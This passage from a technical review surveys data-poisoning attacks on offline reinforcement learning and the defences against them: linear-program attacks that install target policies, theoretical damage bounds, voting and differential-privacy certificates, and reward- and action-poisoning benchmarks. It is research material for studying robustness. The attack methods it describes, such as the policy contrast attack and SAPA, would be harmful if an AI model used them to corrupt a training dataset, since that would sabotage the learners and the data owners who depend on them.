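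where $\iota$ is a small positive margin and the Q values assume that everyone follows the target from the next period on. "Dominant" means that the inequality holds for every $a_{-i}$, and "Markov perfect" that it holds even in situations the agents would never reach by following the policy.

A rational agent will follow such a policy without having to predict the other agents, because the target action is better whatever they do. The attacker needs to assume only that agents avoid actions that are worse in every case. The agents also cannot settle on another equilibrium of the same kind, since a game has at most one with a positive margin.

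Attacking each agent separately can be wasteful, as in a two-player game from the paper. Each cell lists player 1's reward first and player 2's second.

| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both players to choose action 1. This action already gives each player 1 more than action 2, whatever the other player does, so an attacker who uses the dominance condition has nothing to change. A single-agent attack ignores the other player and compares only the average reward of each action. If the data contain nine records of each cell in which the players choose different actions and one of each cell in which they choose the same action, action 1 averages 1.2 for each player and action 2 averages 1.8. A single-agent attack would change the data to reverse this difference, even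 though an agent that sees the joint actions would already choose action 1.

Wu and colleagues use a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, to find the poisoned rewards that minimize the sum of the changes. Because the attacker does not know exactly how the agents learn, the program puts a confidence interval around every estimated reward and transition. It then requires the lower bound on the target action's value to exceed the upper bound on every alternative's by $\iota$. The program computes these bounds backwards from the last period, since uncertainty about later periods affects the value of earlier actions. A solution makes the target action dominant in every game that is plausible given the data, so the attack works on both optimistic and pessimistic learners.

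These wide intervals can rule an attack out. If all rewards must lie between $-b$ and $b$, a game lasts $H$ periods, and $\rho$ is the widest margin of error on any reward, a sufficient condition for an attack is

$$\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho.$$

With ten periods, five states, four joint actions and 95% confidence, this is about 1,000 records of each joint action in each state and period. So a larger dataset can make cautious learners easier to steer, but the attacker then has more records to change.

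Wu and colleagues prove that an attack that tries to make the target action dominant cannot succeed against some learners if even one joint action is missing from the data for some state and period. The attack cost can also be very high with many players, because the target action has to be the best choice against every combination of the others' actions. In their worst case, the cost is proportional to $nA^{n-1}$ for $n$ players with $A$ actions each. With two actions, this factor is 4 for two players and 5,120 for ten.

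### Faking a Nash equilibrium

The same group later studied a less demanding target, a Nash equilibrium, in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its action while the others keep theirs. The paper covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker has to make the target the only Nash equilibrium, or the agents might settle on another one.

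Wu and colleagues prove that a target in which neither player randomises is the unique equilibrium exactly when each player would lose by departing from it alone, in every state and period. When each player has three actions, this condition requires four comparisons, while dominance requires twelve. The smallest successful attack can again be found by solving a linear program.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between making a policy dominant and making it a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the attacker wants both players always to choose rock, and the dataset contains only the five combinations in which at least one player does. The attacker can't make rock dominant because the other four combinations are missing. To make rock against rock a Nash equilibrium, the attacker only has to ensure that paper no longer beats rock. With a margin of 0.01, the attack changes player 1's reward for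 rock against paper from −1 to 0.01 and for paper against rock from 1 to −0.01, a total absolute change of 2.02. Each player's best response to rock is then rock, whatever the players assume about the missing combinations.

In a second experiment, the players choose heads or tails, and the dataset covers every combination, so both attacks are possible. With one record for each combination, the average cost was 1.06 for the Nash attack and 2.06 for the dominance attack. With 100 records each, the costs were 99.47 and 198.38. The Nash attack has a lower cost because it makes a stronger assumption about the victims. It assumes they compute an equilibrium, while the dominance attack assumes only that they avoid plainly inferior actions.

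This attacker can make both players choose rock every time, but it generally cannot make them adopt a policy that randomises, such as choosing rock exactly half the time. Even a tiny change in the rewards shifts the probabilities in a randomised equilibrium, so a target that is the unique equilibrium for one estimate of the game is not an equilibrium for estimates very close to it. If the attacker is at all uncertain about which estimate the agents will use, no dataset can guarantee that they adopt the target.

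## Theory of the worst damage a limited attacker can do

Suppose a data owner knows only that at most 1% of the records are false, and not which policy an attacker wants to install or whether there is an attacker at all. It would be useful for the owner to know how much return the agent could lose, whatever those records contain, and how much a better learning algorithm would reduce that loss. Knowing how much an attacker must change the data to install one chosen policy is of limited use in this situation.

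Theorists combine the two questions in a single quantity. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, here an undiscounted sum over $H$ steps. An algorithm $L$ learns from the dataset $f(D)$ that an attack $f$ makes out of the clean data $D$. The worst damage is

$$\min_{L}\;\max_{M,\,f}\;\Big[J_M(\pi^*) - J_M\big(L(f(D))\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy in $M$, the maximum covers all environments and all attacks within the budget, and the minimum covers all learning algorithms. A lower bound on this quantity is a loss that no algorithm can rule out. An upper bound comes from one particular algorithm and limits what any attacker can do to it. The attacker's objective is untargeted degradation, but the upper bounds also hold against an attacker with a target policy, who cannot lower the return by more than an attacker who wants nothing else.

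### A loss that no learner can rule out

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes its threat model, $\epsilon$-contamination, from robust statistics. The attacker inspects all $N$ clean records and replaces up to $\epsilon N$ of them with any records at all, including false states and actions, so $\epsilon$ is the maximum poisoning rate. The learner receives the resulting data with no indication of which records are false.

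For linear MDPs with $d$ features, provably no algorithm can guarantee a loss below some fixed constant times $dH\epsilon$. The factor $H$ appears because an agent that makes a slightly worse choice at every step loses in proportion to the number of steps. The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can concentrate changes on one feature. A small version of the construction behind this bound has one state and ten actions, and the agent chooses an action 100 times in a row. Each action has its own feature, so $d = 10$. The dataset holds 10,000 records, and every reward is 0 or 1.

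1. However the data collector divides the records, at least one action appears in no more than a tenth of them. Suppose this rare action has 1,000 records.
2. With $\epsilon$ = 1%, the attacker can change 100 records. Spread evenly, they would make up 1% of the data on each action. If they all concern the rare action, they make up 10% of its data, which is $d\epsilon$, and can move its average reward by 0.1.
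3. Now imagine two worlds. In both, one common action pays 1 with a probability of 0.05, and the eight other common actions pay nothing. In the first world the rare action pays nothing either. In the second it pays 1 with a probability of 0.1, which makes it the best action.
4. In the second world, the clean data shows about 100 payments for the rare action. The attacker changes them all to 0, and the dataset looks just like one from the first world.
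5. The learner cannot tell which world it is in. Always choosing the common action loses 0.05 per step in the second world, and always choosing the rare one loses 0.05 per step in the first. Dividing its time equally loses 0.025 per step in both, and no other division has a smaller worst case.

Over 100 steps, the learner therefore risks losing at least 2.5, which is a quarter of $dH\epsilon$. The best policy earns 5 in the first world and 10 in the second. The number of payments in the clean data varies by chance, so the attacker's budget is not always large enough to erase them, but the proof shows that it is at least a quarter of the time.

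More data does not help, because the attacker's allowance grows with the dataset. Choosing more carefully which actions to record does not help either, because the first step holds for every choice. The attacker only has to change rewards, and can plan the attack from how often each action tends to appear, without seeing the records. If there are 100 actions and $\epsilon$ is still 1%, the attacker can replace every record of the rarest one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once $d$ reaches $1/\epsilon$.

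This differs from classic results in robust statistics, in which the error from contaminated data does not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner having to estimate $d$ separate averages from one shared dataset, which lets the attacker concentrate all the corruption on one of them. For online learning, the best lower bound they knew of was of order $H\epsilon$, without the factor $d$. An online learner can try a rare action more often until it is no longer rare in the data.

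The theorem concerns the worst environment, so $dH\epsilon$ does not predict the damage in any particular application. In the example, the values of the two best actions differ by about as much as the attacker can move an average. If the common action gave a reward of 0.9 and no other gave more than 0.3, the same attack would not change the learner's choice. In practice, a low overall poisoning rate is weak reassurance when some important actions have few records.

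### What a careful learner can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the lower bound and works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, using regression that tolerates a fraction of arbitrary data points.

The stronger guarantee requires the data to cover everything. The measure of coverage is $\xi$, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. In a table of states and actions, this is simply the share of records that show the rarest pair. The loss is then at most a constant times

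$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma+H)^2 H^3\,\text{poly}(d)}{\xi^2 N}} \;+\; \frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards and poly($d$) is a polynomial in $d$. The first term disappears as the dataset grows, while the second remains however much data there is. Since $\xi$ cannot exceed $1/d$, the second term is at best of order $H^3 d\epsilon$ when the noise is small. It has the same dependence on $d$ and $\epsilon$ as the lower bound but is larger by a factor of $H^2$, or 100 for episodes of ten steps. Uneven data makes it worse. With ten state-action pairs, the bound is five times larger if the rarest pair has 2% of the records than if every pair has 10%. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $\xi$, the guarantee is empty.

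When the data covers only some policies, the learner needs pessimism, but the usual penalty is not enough. It shrinks as records of an action accumulate, whereas a fixed share of false records does as much harm in a large dataset as in a small one. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term that does not shrink, which in the tabular case is roughly $H\sqrt{\epsilon/\nu(s,a)}$, where $\nu(s,a)$ is the share of records that contain the state-action pair. Compared with any policy that the data covers, the loss that more data cannot remove is then of order $H^2 d\sqrt{\kappa\epsilon}$. In the tabular case, $\kappa$ equals the coverage constant $C^\pi$ introduced earlier. Because of the square root, this guarantee is much weaker than the full-coverage bound at low poisoning rates. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 1% to 0.01% shrinks the full-coverage bound a hundredfold but this one only tenfold.

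The learner has to know $\epsilon$, or a close upper limit on it, to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues use a choice between two actions to prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement without full coverage. Suppose 2% of the records show action X, with an average reward of 0.75, and 98% show action Y, with an average of 0.5. If the data is clean, X is better. If 1% of all records are false, the attacker may have changed the reward from 0 to 1 in half of X's records, which would make X's true average 0.25. An algorithm that reliably finds the best action in clean data must choose X, so it loses 0.25 if the data is poisoned this way. If only 1% of the records show X, the attacker can rewrite them all, and the loss can reach 0.5.

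A learner that knows $\epsilon$ is 1% would subtract about 0.71 from X's value and 0.10 from Y's (ignoring constants) and choose Y. That is the right choice under attack, but it gives up 0.25 if the data is not poisoned. A data owner who overestimates the poisoning rate therefore loses performance.

The bound on damage can depend on the number of relevant features instead of the total number, $d$. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) study problems in which only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions. When the data covers the best policy, the damage in their bound grows with $\sqrt{s\kappa\epsilon}$, compared with $\sqrt{d\kappa\epsilon}$ in earlier analysis. If only ten of 1,000 features are relevant, this term is ten times smaller. Their most accurate estimator must search subsets of features, which is impractical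 for large problems, and the faster alternative has a weaker guarantee.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the contamination model to several agents that learn from people's preferences. Its bound on the error in each agent's estimated reward grows exponentially with episode length. Lengthening an episode from five steps to ten multiplies the bound by about 148, so even a very low poisoning rate can make the bound too large to guarantee anything useful.

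### Counting false records and adding up changes

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure the budget by the size of the changes. For each recorded step, they compare the expected reward plus next-state value under the true environment with the same quantity under the corrupted one. The corruption level $\zeta$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all steps of all $n$ episodes. In linear MDPs with evenly explored data, the extra loss of their algorithm is of order $d\zeta/n$. They adapt Zhang and colleagues' construction to prove that no algorithm can improve on this order, even if it is given $\zeta$.

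Ye and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to unusual records. A record of a rare action strongly influences the estimate for that action, and the attacker in the lower bound exploits this. How unusual a record is depends on the weights of all the others, so the algorithm recalculates the weights until they converge. The guarantee requires a known $\zeta$ and a dataset that covers every direction well. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tuned the setting that $\zeta$ should determine, which requires a trustworthy way to compare the resulting policies.

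The two budgets can rank the same attacks in opposite ways. The table assumes 10,000 one-step episodes with true rewards between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Poisoning rate $\epsilon$ | Total size $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change 100 rewards from 0 to 1 | 1% | 100 |
| Shift every reward by 0.01 | 100% | 100 |
| Record one reward as 1,000 | 0.01% | About 1,000 |

With $d = 10$, the expression $d\zeta/n$ equals 0.1 for each of the first two attacks. A bound based on $\epsilon$ gives no guarantee against the second, because that attack changes every record, though only slightly. The third attack uses very little of the $\epsilon$ budget, and a robust regression can discard its single absurd value, but the attack makes the $\zeta$ bound meaningless. A limit on $\zeta$ suits slight, widespread distortion, such as errors from a miscalibrated sensor, while a limit on $\epsilon$ suits an attacker who controls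 a few contributors and can write anything in their records.

If each false record counts as a change of 1, then $\zeta = \epsilon nH$ and $d\zeta/n$ becomes $dH\epsilon$, the same expression as in Zhang and colleagues' lower bound. But Ye and colleagues cap the return of a whole episode at 1, while Zhang and colleagues allow up to 1 per step. As a share of the maximum return, $dH\epsilon$ is therefore $H$ times larger in Ye and colleagues' setting, where one false record can shift a value by as much as the maximum return of an entire episode.

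The two papers also assume different attackers. Ye and colleagues' attacker interferes during data collection, so a false next state changes the rest of the episode, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker edits the dataset after it has been collected.

### Certificates from voting

A bound of order $dH\epsilon$ contains unspecified constants and compares the agent with an unknown best policy, so a data owner cannot use it to confirm that a particular agent will still brake if someone has altered five episodes. A certificate can provide that guarantee because it applies to one dataset and one training procedure. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first practical way to compute certificates against general poisoning in offline reinforcement learning.

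The method divides the dataset into, for example, 50 parts. A fixed rule assigns each recorded episode to a part using only that episode's contents, so altering one episode never moves another to a different part. An ordinary algorithm then trains a separate policy on each part. Once deployed, the 50 policies vote on every action.

Each policy is trained on a separate part of the data, so adding or removing one episode can affect only one policy. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, since the new version may land in a different part. Suppose 40 policies vote to go forward, eight to wait and two to go back. Each policy the attacker corrupts can move one vote from "forward" to "wait", which shrinks the lead of 32 by two. After 15 changes, "forward" still wins by 25 votes to 23. The certified poisoning size for this state is therefore at least 15, which covers 15 added episodes or seven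 replaced ones, whatever the false episodes contain.

The table gives the average certified size over the steps of an episode for simple voting with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a Q function with a neural network. The scores come from clean data and compare one policy trained on all the data with the vote of 50 policies.

| Environment | Certified size, 30 parts | Certified size, 50 parts | Score of a single policy | Score of the vote |
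|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a busy road) | 9.90 | 16.78 | 12.00 | 10.95 |
| Highway (simulated driving) | 4.38 | 7.16 | 28.90 | 29.05 |
| Breakout (bouncing a ball at bricks) | 1.08 | 2.07 | 97.60 | 60.25 |

Freeway is easy to certify because going forward is nearly always right, so the policies tend to agree. Breakout is harder because it needs frequent changes of direction, and its average certified size of 2.07 covers only one replaced episode. Even the largest certified sizes for single decisions are only about 0.02% of the 121,892 episodes in the Freeway dataset and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout dataset.

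Wu and colleagues compute the certificate from a clean dataset, which a defender who suspects poisoning does not have. But the counting argument also applies to the suspect data. If policies trained on that data favor a decision by more than $2K$ votes, an attack of size $K$ or less cannot have changed the decision.

### One decision or the total return

COPA has separate certificates for two attacker goals. The first is to change a single decision, such as making the agent turn left at a particular junction. The second is to lower the agent's total reward in any way.

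The certificate for a single action limits an attacker who wants to change that action. It counts even a harmless change as a failure. If two routes are equally good and the vote between them splits 26 to 24, the certified size is close to zero, though switching routes would not reduce the agent's return. High certificates in most states also do not protect the return, because the attacker can concentrate on the others. In Breakout, the attacker can target the moment when the ball approaches the paddle, when a single wrong movement can lose the ball.

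The certificate for return limits the second attacker. For a poisoning size $K$, a search program starts from the initial state and finds every action that an attack of that size could make the vote produce. It follows each action to the next state and repeats the calculation there, building a tree of every possible episode. The certified return is the lowest total reward along any branch. The certificate allows the agent's actions to change, so it does not rule out a target policy that earns about as much as the original.

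The search requires an environment with no randomness and a fixed starting state, and the tree can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues therefore certified only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, though they covered all 30 steps of Highway. Even without poisoning, the policies earn only 4 points in these runs of Freeway and 2 in Breakout, so the certificates apply to small fragments of those two games.

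Wu and colleagues also found that targeted attacks can be harder to compute than untargeted ones. In a version of COPA that pools the votes from several recent states, an attacker can quickly find the smallest attack that changes an action to any other. Finding the smallest attack that produces a specific action is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Sun and colleagues argued that untargeted attacks are harder because the attacker must discover which behaviour is harmful, but this is unnecessary when any different action will do.

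### Certificates from differential privacy

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the partitions with differential privacy. This technique's original purpose was to protect the people in a dataset by limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. The same limit applies to a poisoner's data. During training, the algorithm caps the influence of each record or episode on every update and then adds random noise. Liu and colleagues train 50 copies of the policy this way.

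Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in at most $r$ records or episodes. For every set $S$ of possible policies, the training procedure ensures that

$$\Pr[\pi_{D} \in S] \;\le\; e^{\eta}\, \Pr[\pi_{D'} \in S] + \delta,$$

where $\eta$ grows with $r$ and shrinks as the noise increases, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. If the return always lies between 0 and $b$, it follows that

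$$J(\pi_{D'}) \ge e^{-\eta}\big(J(\pi_{D}) - b\delta\big).$$

With a clean return of 80, $b = 100$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the expected return after the attack is at least 48.5. The copies also vote on actions, which gives a certificate for single decisions. In practice Liu and colleagues mostly use Rényi differential privacy, a related definition that bounds the combined effect of many noisy updates more tightly.

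This approach needs no search tree, so it works in random environments, with continuous actions such as joint forces, and for full episodes. It certifies the expected return of the policy, while COPA certifies one deterministic run. Because Liu and colleagues estimate returns and votes from samples, their guarantees hold only with high probability.

The reported improvement over COPA is much larger as a share of the dataset than as a number of episodes. In Freeway, the new method guarantees that the return will fall by less than half with up to 7.17% of episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. However, 0.008% of the new method's 976 Freeway episodes would be less than one episode, so COPA's percentage must refer to its own, much larger dataset.

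| | Freeway, COPA | Freeway, Liu and colleagues | Breakout, COPA | Breakout, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified share of episodes | 0.008% | 7.17% | 0.0075% | 2.05% |
| Episodes in the dataset | 121,892 | 976 | 209,049 | 3,648 |
| Certified number of episodes | About 10 | About 70 | About 16 | About 75 |

The gain is about sevenfold in Freeway and fivefold in Breakout when measured by the number of false episodes, and roughly 900-fold and 270-fold when measured by their share of the data. The number is more relevant if each false episode takes effort to produce, and the share is more relevant if the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the sources.

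For single decisions, Liu and colleagues compare the methods at noise levels that give similar clean scores. With DQN, the average certified size in Freeway rises from 10.1 episodes to 58.7. In Breakout it rises only from 6.6 to 7.6, although the largest size for any one state rises from 25 to 99.

An attacker who can pick individual records is harder to guard against than one who corrupts whole episodes. For the same guaranteed return, the method tolerates only about ten times as many false records as false episodes, although an episode contains around a thousand records. In Freeway, it would tolerate about 700 false records out of two million, or 0.035%.

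The protection also lowers performance. In HalfCheetah, the average clean return falls from 96.47 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as the noise increases. In Breakout, the highest noise level reduces the clean score from 385.4 to 268.4 with DQN, and from 389.3 to 102.7 with C51, an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns.

### Actual attacks and certified floors

A certified floor is an average return that no attack within the budget can push the agent below, but known attacks may not come close to it. Liu and colleagues tried two simple attacks on a defended HalfCheetah agent whose clean return was 87.0. One replaced the rewards in some episodes with random numbers, and the other reversed their sign.

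| Share of episodes attacked | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.73 | 68.49 | 48.76 |
| 20% | 75.94 | 60.97 | 23.17 |

Reversing the rewards in 10% of episodes lowered the agent's score by about 18.5 points, roughly half of the 38.2-point maximum loss that the certificate allows. Random rewards lowered it by about a fifth of that maximum. Neither attack takes the defence into account, so a better attacker might push the score closer to the certified minimum. That minimum might also be lower than any attack can reach, since the proof allows for attacks that may not exist in this environment. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

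The general bounds also leave open how much damage a realistic attacker could do. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' proof knows the environment and hides a rare action that is slightly better than the alternatives. An attacker without this knowledge would first have to find such an action, and many datasets may not contain one. Benchmark experiments can measure how much particular attacks reduce particular victims' returns, but an unsuccessful attack does not rule out a more damaging one within the same budget.

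The certificates for return also depend on information that a defender may not have. Liu and colleagues estimate the clean return by running the trained policies 500 times in an untampered simulator, whereas a hospital would have to use off-policy evaluation. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the unavoidable factor $d$ also applies to off-policy evaluation, and neither COPA nor the later method certifies an evaluation made from poisoned data.

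## Benchmark experiments on lowering overall performance

An attacker who wants a generally worse agent could reverse the sign of every reward in the dataset, so that the best behaviour looks like the worst. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) made this change to standard benchmark datasets in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and many offline learners still found good policies. Some scored higher than with the true rewards. An attacker can respond by choosing false rewards more carefully, or by changing the recorded states and actions.

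### Good policies from false rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, nearly all of them on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 datasets of robot-arm tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true values. They then ran the agents in the simulator and scored them by the true rewards.

The table shows results for two of the five victims. ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, judges each policy by a low estimate of its value that still fits the data. The Decision Transformer chooses each action by predicting it from recent events and a desired return. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

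| Dataset | Victim | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| HalfCheetah expert | ATAC | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | Decision Transformer | 108.5 | 108.4 | 108.5 | 108.4 | 103.0 |

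On the Hopper medium data, ATAC with negated rewards scored far above behaviour cloning, so it was doing more than imitating the records. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and data coverage. The true Hopper reward favours staying upright and moving forward. With the rewards negated, falling over immediately would seem the better choice, because it ends the episode and stops the penalties. But the researchers had deleted the steps in which the robot falls, so the learner has no record of what falling leads to, and pessimism gives it a very low estimated value. Suppose the lowest negated reward is −3 and the discount factor is 0.99. Running forever then gives a return of at least $-3/(1-0.99) = -300$, while ATAC's settings allow the estimated value of unrecorded behaviour to sink to −600, so running still rates above falling.

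Li and colleagues prove a general version. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \text{ never leaving the states and actions in the data,}$$

where $\tilde J$ is the return under the false rewards. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. False rewards do little harm if every policy that comes close to solving the problem is also good under the true rewards. Data from an expert has this property, because the only way to stay within it is to act like the expert. Mediocre data can have it too if bad episodes end early, since the agent then has to follow the longer episodes, which are the better ones. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, ATAC succeeded in 92% of trials with negated rewards and 82% with the true ones, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning.

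Other datasets lack this property. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and the medium-expert data contains both good and mediocre running, so an agent can stay within the data and still do poorly. The medium-replay data for Hopper comes from many different policies and shows many ways of staying upright. In both cases, negating the rewards cut ATAC's score by more than half. Wider coverage can therefore make a dataset more vulnerable to false rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' theory of contaminated data, wider coverage improves the guarantee, but that guarantee concerns data with a small share of false records. In these experiments every reward is false, and the learner can get useful information only from the recorded behaviour.

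The experiments probably overstate how well a real victim would do. For each kind of false reward, Li and colleagues tuned the victim's degree of pessimism by its true score in the simulator, which a victim with only poisoned data could not do. Deleting the falls can also raise the victim's score, because an agent trained on data with falls can stay within the data by falling. But the deletion can lower scores too. On the Walker2d medium data, CQL scored 81.4 normally and 14.5 with negated rewards, but only 2.1 with true rewards once the falls were missing, so its failure in that experiment is little evidence about the effect of false rewards.

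### Making bad policies look good

A more careful attacker can accept that the learner will stay close to the data and try to mislead it within those limits. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a black-box attacker who wants one set of false rewards to work against every efficient algorithm. If $\Delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th reward, the attacker solves

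$$\min_{\Delta}\; V \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[J(\pi_A)] \le V \;\text{ for every } A \in \mathcal{L}, \quad \max_i |\Delta_i| \le B, \quad \sum_i |\Delta_i| \le C.$$

Here $J$ is the true return, $\pi_A$ is the policy that algorithm $A$ learns from the poisoned data, and $V$ is a return that no algorithm in the class $\mathcal{L}$ exceeds on average. The two budgets limit the largest single change and the total change. (One formula in the paper limits the number of changed rewards instead of the largest change, but the text and experiments use the largest change.)

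The class $\mathcal{L}$ contains the algorithms whose policy performs within $\delta$ of the best policy the data supports. Some restriction is necessary because no attack could affect an algorithm that ignored the data and always produced the same good policy. The class also excludes behaviour cloning.

Every algorithm in $\mathcal{L}$ treats the false rewards as genuine and finds a nearly optimal supported policy for them. The attack therefore succeeds if, under the false rewards, some bad supported policy beats every good one by more than $\delta$. If a good policy has a true return of 100, a bad one has a true return of 20 and $\delta$ is 5, the attacker has to shift the difference between their apparent returns by more than 85. In Xu and colleagues' policy contrast attack, the attacker uses a learning algorithm to find good and bad policies that the data supports, then raises the rewards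 for actions typical of the bad ones and lowers those for actions typical of the good ones. Making only one of these changes was less effective.

Earlier studies mostly tested offline learners by reversing the signs of randomly chosen rewards. A short calculation shows why this is weak. If the attacker reverses a random share $p$ of the rewards, the average recorded reward for each action becomes

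$$(1-p)R - pR = (1-2p)R.$$

With $p = 0.3$, every average shrinks to 40% of its true value, but the best policy stays the same. The noise can still cause errors when the learner has few records. Xu and colleagues likewise observed that a victim usually learns almost as well as it would without the attack when fewer than half the rewards are reversed.

They gave the policy contrast attack the same budget that reversing 30% of the rewards requires. This large budget allows a single reward to change by twice the largest reward in the dataset, and the total change to reach about 60% of the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The table gives the victims' scores, averaged over five runs. "Policy inversion" and "policy promotion" are attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning, and both target arbitrary policies, whether or not the data supports them.

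| Dataset and victim | Clean | Policy contrast | 30% of rewards reversed | Policy inversion | Policy promotion | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 88.95 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 88.22 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 1.72 | 1.07 |
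| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 77.45 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 37.5 | 60.21 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 86.05 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 488.4 | 331.4 | 414.3 | 359.4 | 402.6 | 99.3 |

The policy contrast attack removed 32% of the total score, about twice as much as random reversal. Two datasets account for about two-thirds of that loss. Simpler attacks did more damage than the policy contrast attack on two datasets. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, policy promotion reduced IQL's score to 1.72, while the policy contrast attack left it at 37.8. On Hopper medium-replay, policy inversion and random reversal both did more damage, though by margins about as large as the variation between runs. The worst case for a data owner is the most damaging attack on each dataset. This gives a sum of 284.2, excluding full reversal,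 which alters the data far more.

These losses fit the survival-instinct explanation. The most damaging limited attack cut the score by at least 60% on each of the three medium-replay datasets, but by no more than 23% on the other three. On Walker2d medium, CQL kept 67.7 of its 81.8 points even with every reward reversed. The results on the two medium-expert datasets fit less well, because full reversal reduced both scores to below 17. Li and colleagues' ATAC agents scored 90.4 on Hopper medium-expert after the same change, but their experiment used a different victim algorithm and a dataset from which the falls had been deleted.

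Behaviour cloning is another baseline for judging the damage, since false rewards cannot affect it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it scored a total of 271.5 on the same six tasks. After the policy contrast attack, each of the six victims still scored higher than behaviour cloning did on the same task. The implementations differ, so small gaps mean little, but the attack seems to have removed much of the advantage of learning from rewards. By this standard, policy promotion did far more damage on HalfCheetah medium-replay, where the victim scored 1.72 and behaviour cloning scored 35.9.

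Each dataset in the table was tested with only one victim algorithm, so the effect of the data cannot be separated from that of the algorithm. Xu and colleagues tested the claim of universality with four algorithms on Hopper medium-expert. All four lost performance, but AWAC lost much less than the others. Halving the limit on each change made the attack slightly more damaging, apparently because the attacker could then spread the total budget over more records.

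### Changing states and actions

The survival instinct relies on recorded behaviour, so it offers little protection when the attacker changes that behaviour. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, replaced selected actions in the Walker2d medium-expert data, and the Decision Transformer's score fell from 107.7 to 27.6. Its score on this task had barely fallen when Li and colleagues reversed every reward.

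SAPA, an attack by He and colleagues, is designed for datasets without rewards, such as driving records that contain only what human drivers observed and did. The attacker has to work out which actions matter most, and SAPA does this with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides a group's result among its members by averaging what each one adds to the others. Here the members are the steps of an episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the expected score is 2 when neither is known, 5 when only the first is known, 4 when only the second is known and 10 when both are known. The first step adds 3 on its own and 6 after the second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.5. The second step adds 2 on its own and 5 after the first, so its value is 3.5.

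SAPA replaces rewards with a scoring function trained to distinguish an expert's actions from others, so the attacker needs a small set of expert records. Across six combinations of dataset and victim, the average score was 100.2 on clean data. It fell to 41.4 when the attacker chose actions at random, to 25.1 with a selection method that uses rewards, and to 23.8 with SAPA. SAPA lowered the score most in every case except CQL on HalfCheetah, where the score was 17.4 with the reward-based method and 18.7 with SAPA.

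Much of the damage seems to come from altering actions at all, since even random selection cut the average score by more than half. For BCQ on HalfCheetah, the score was 24.8 under random selection and 23.2 under SAPA. He and colleagues do not state a poisoning rate, so the attack's efficiency cannot be determined.

#### Removing rare behaviour

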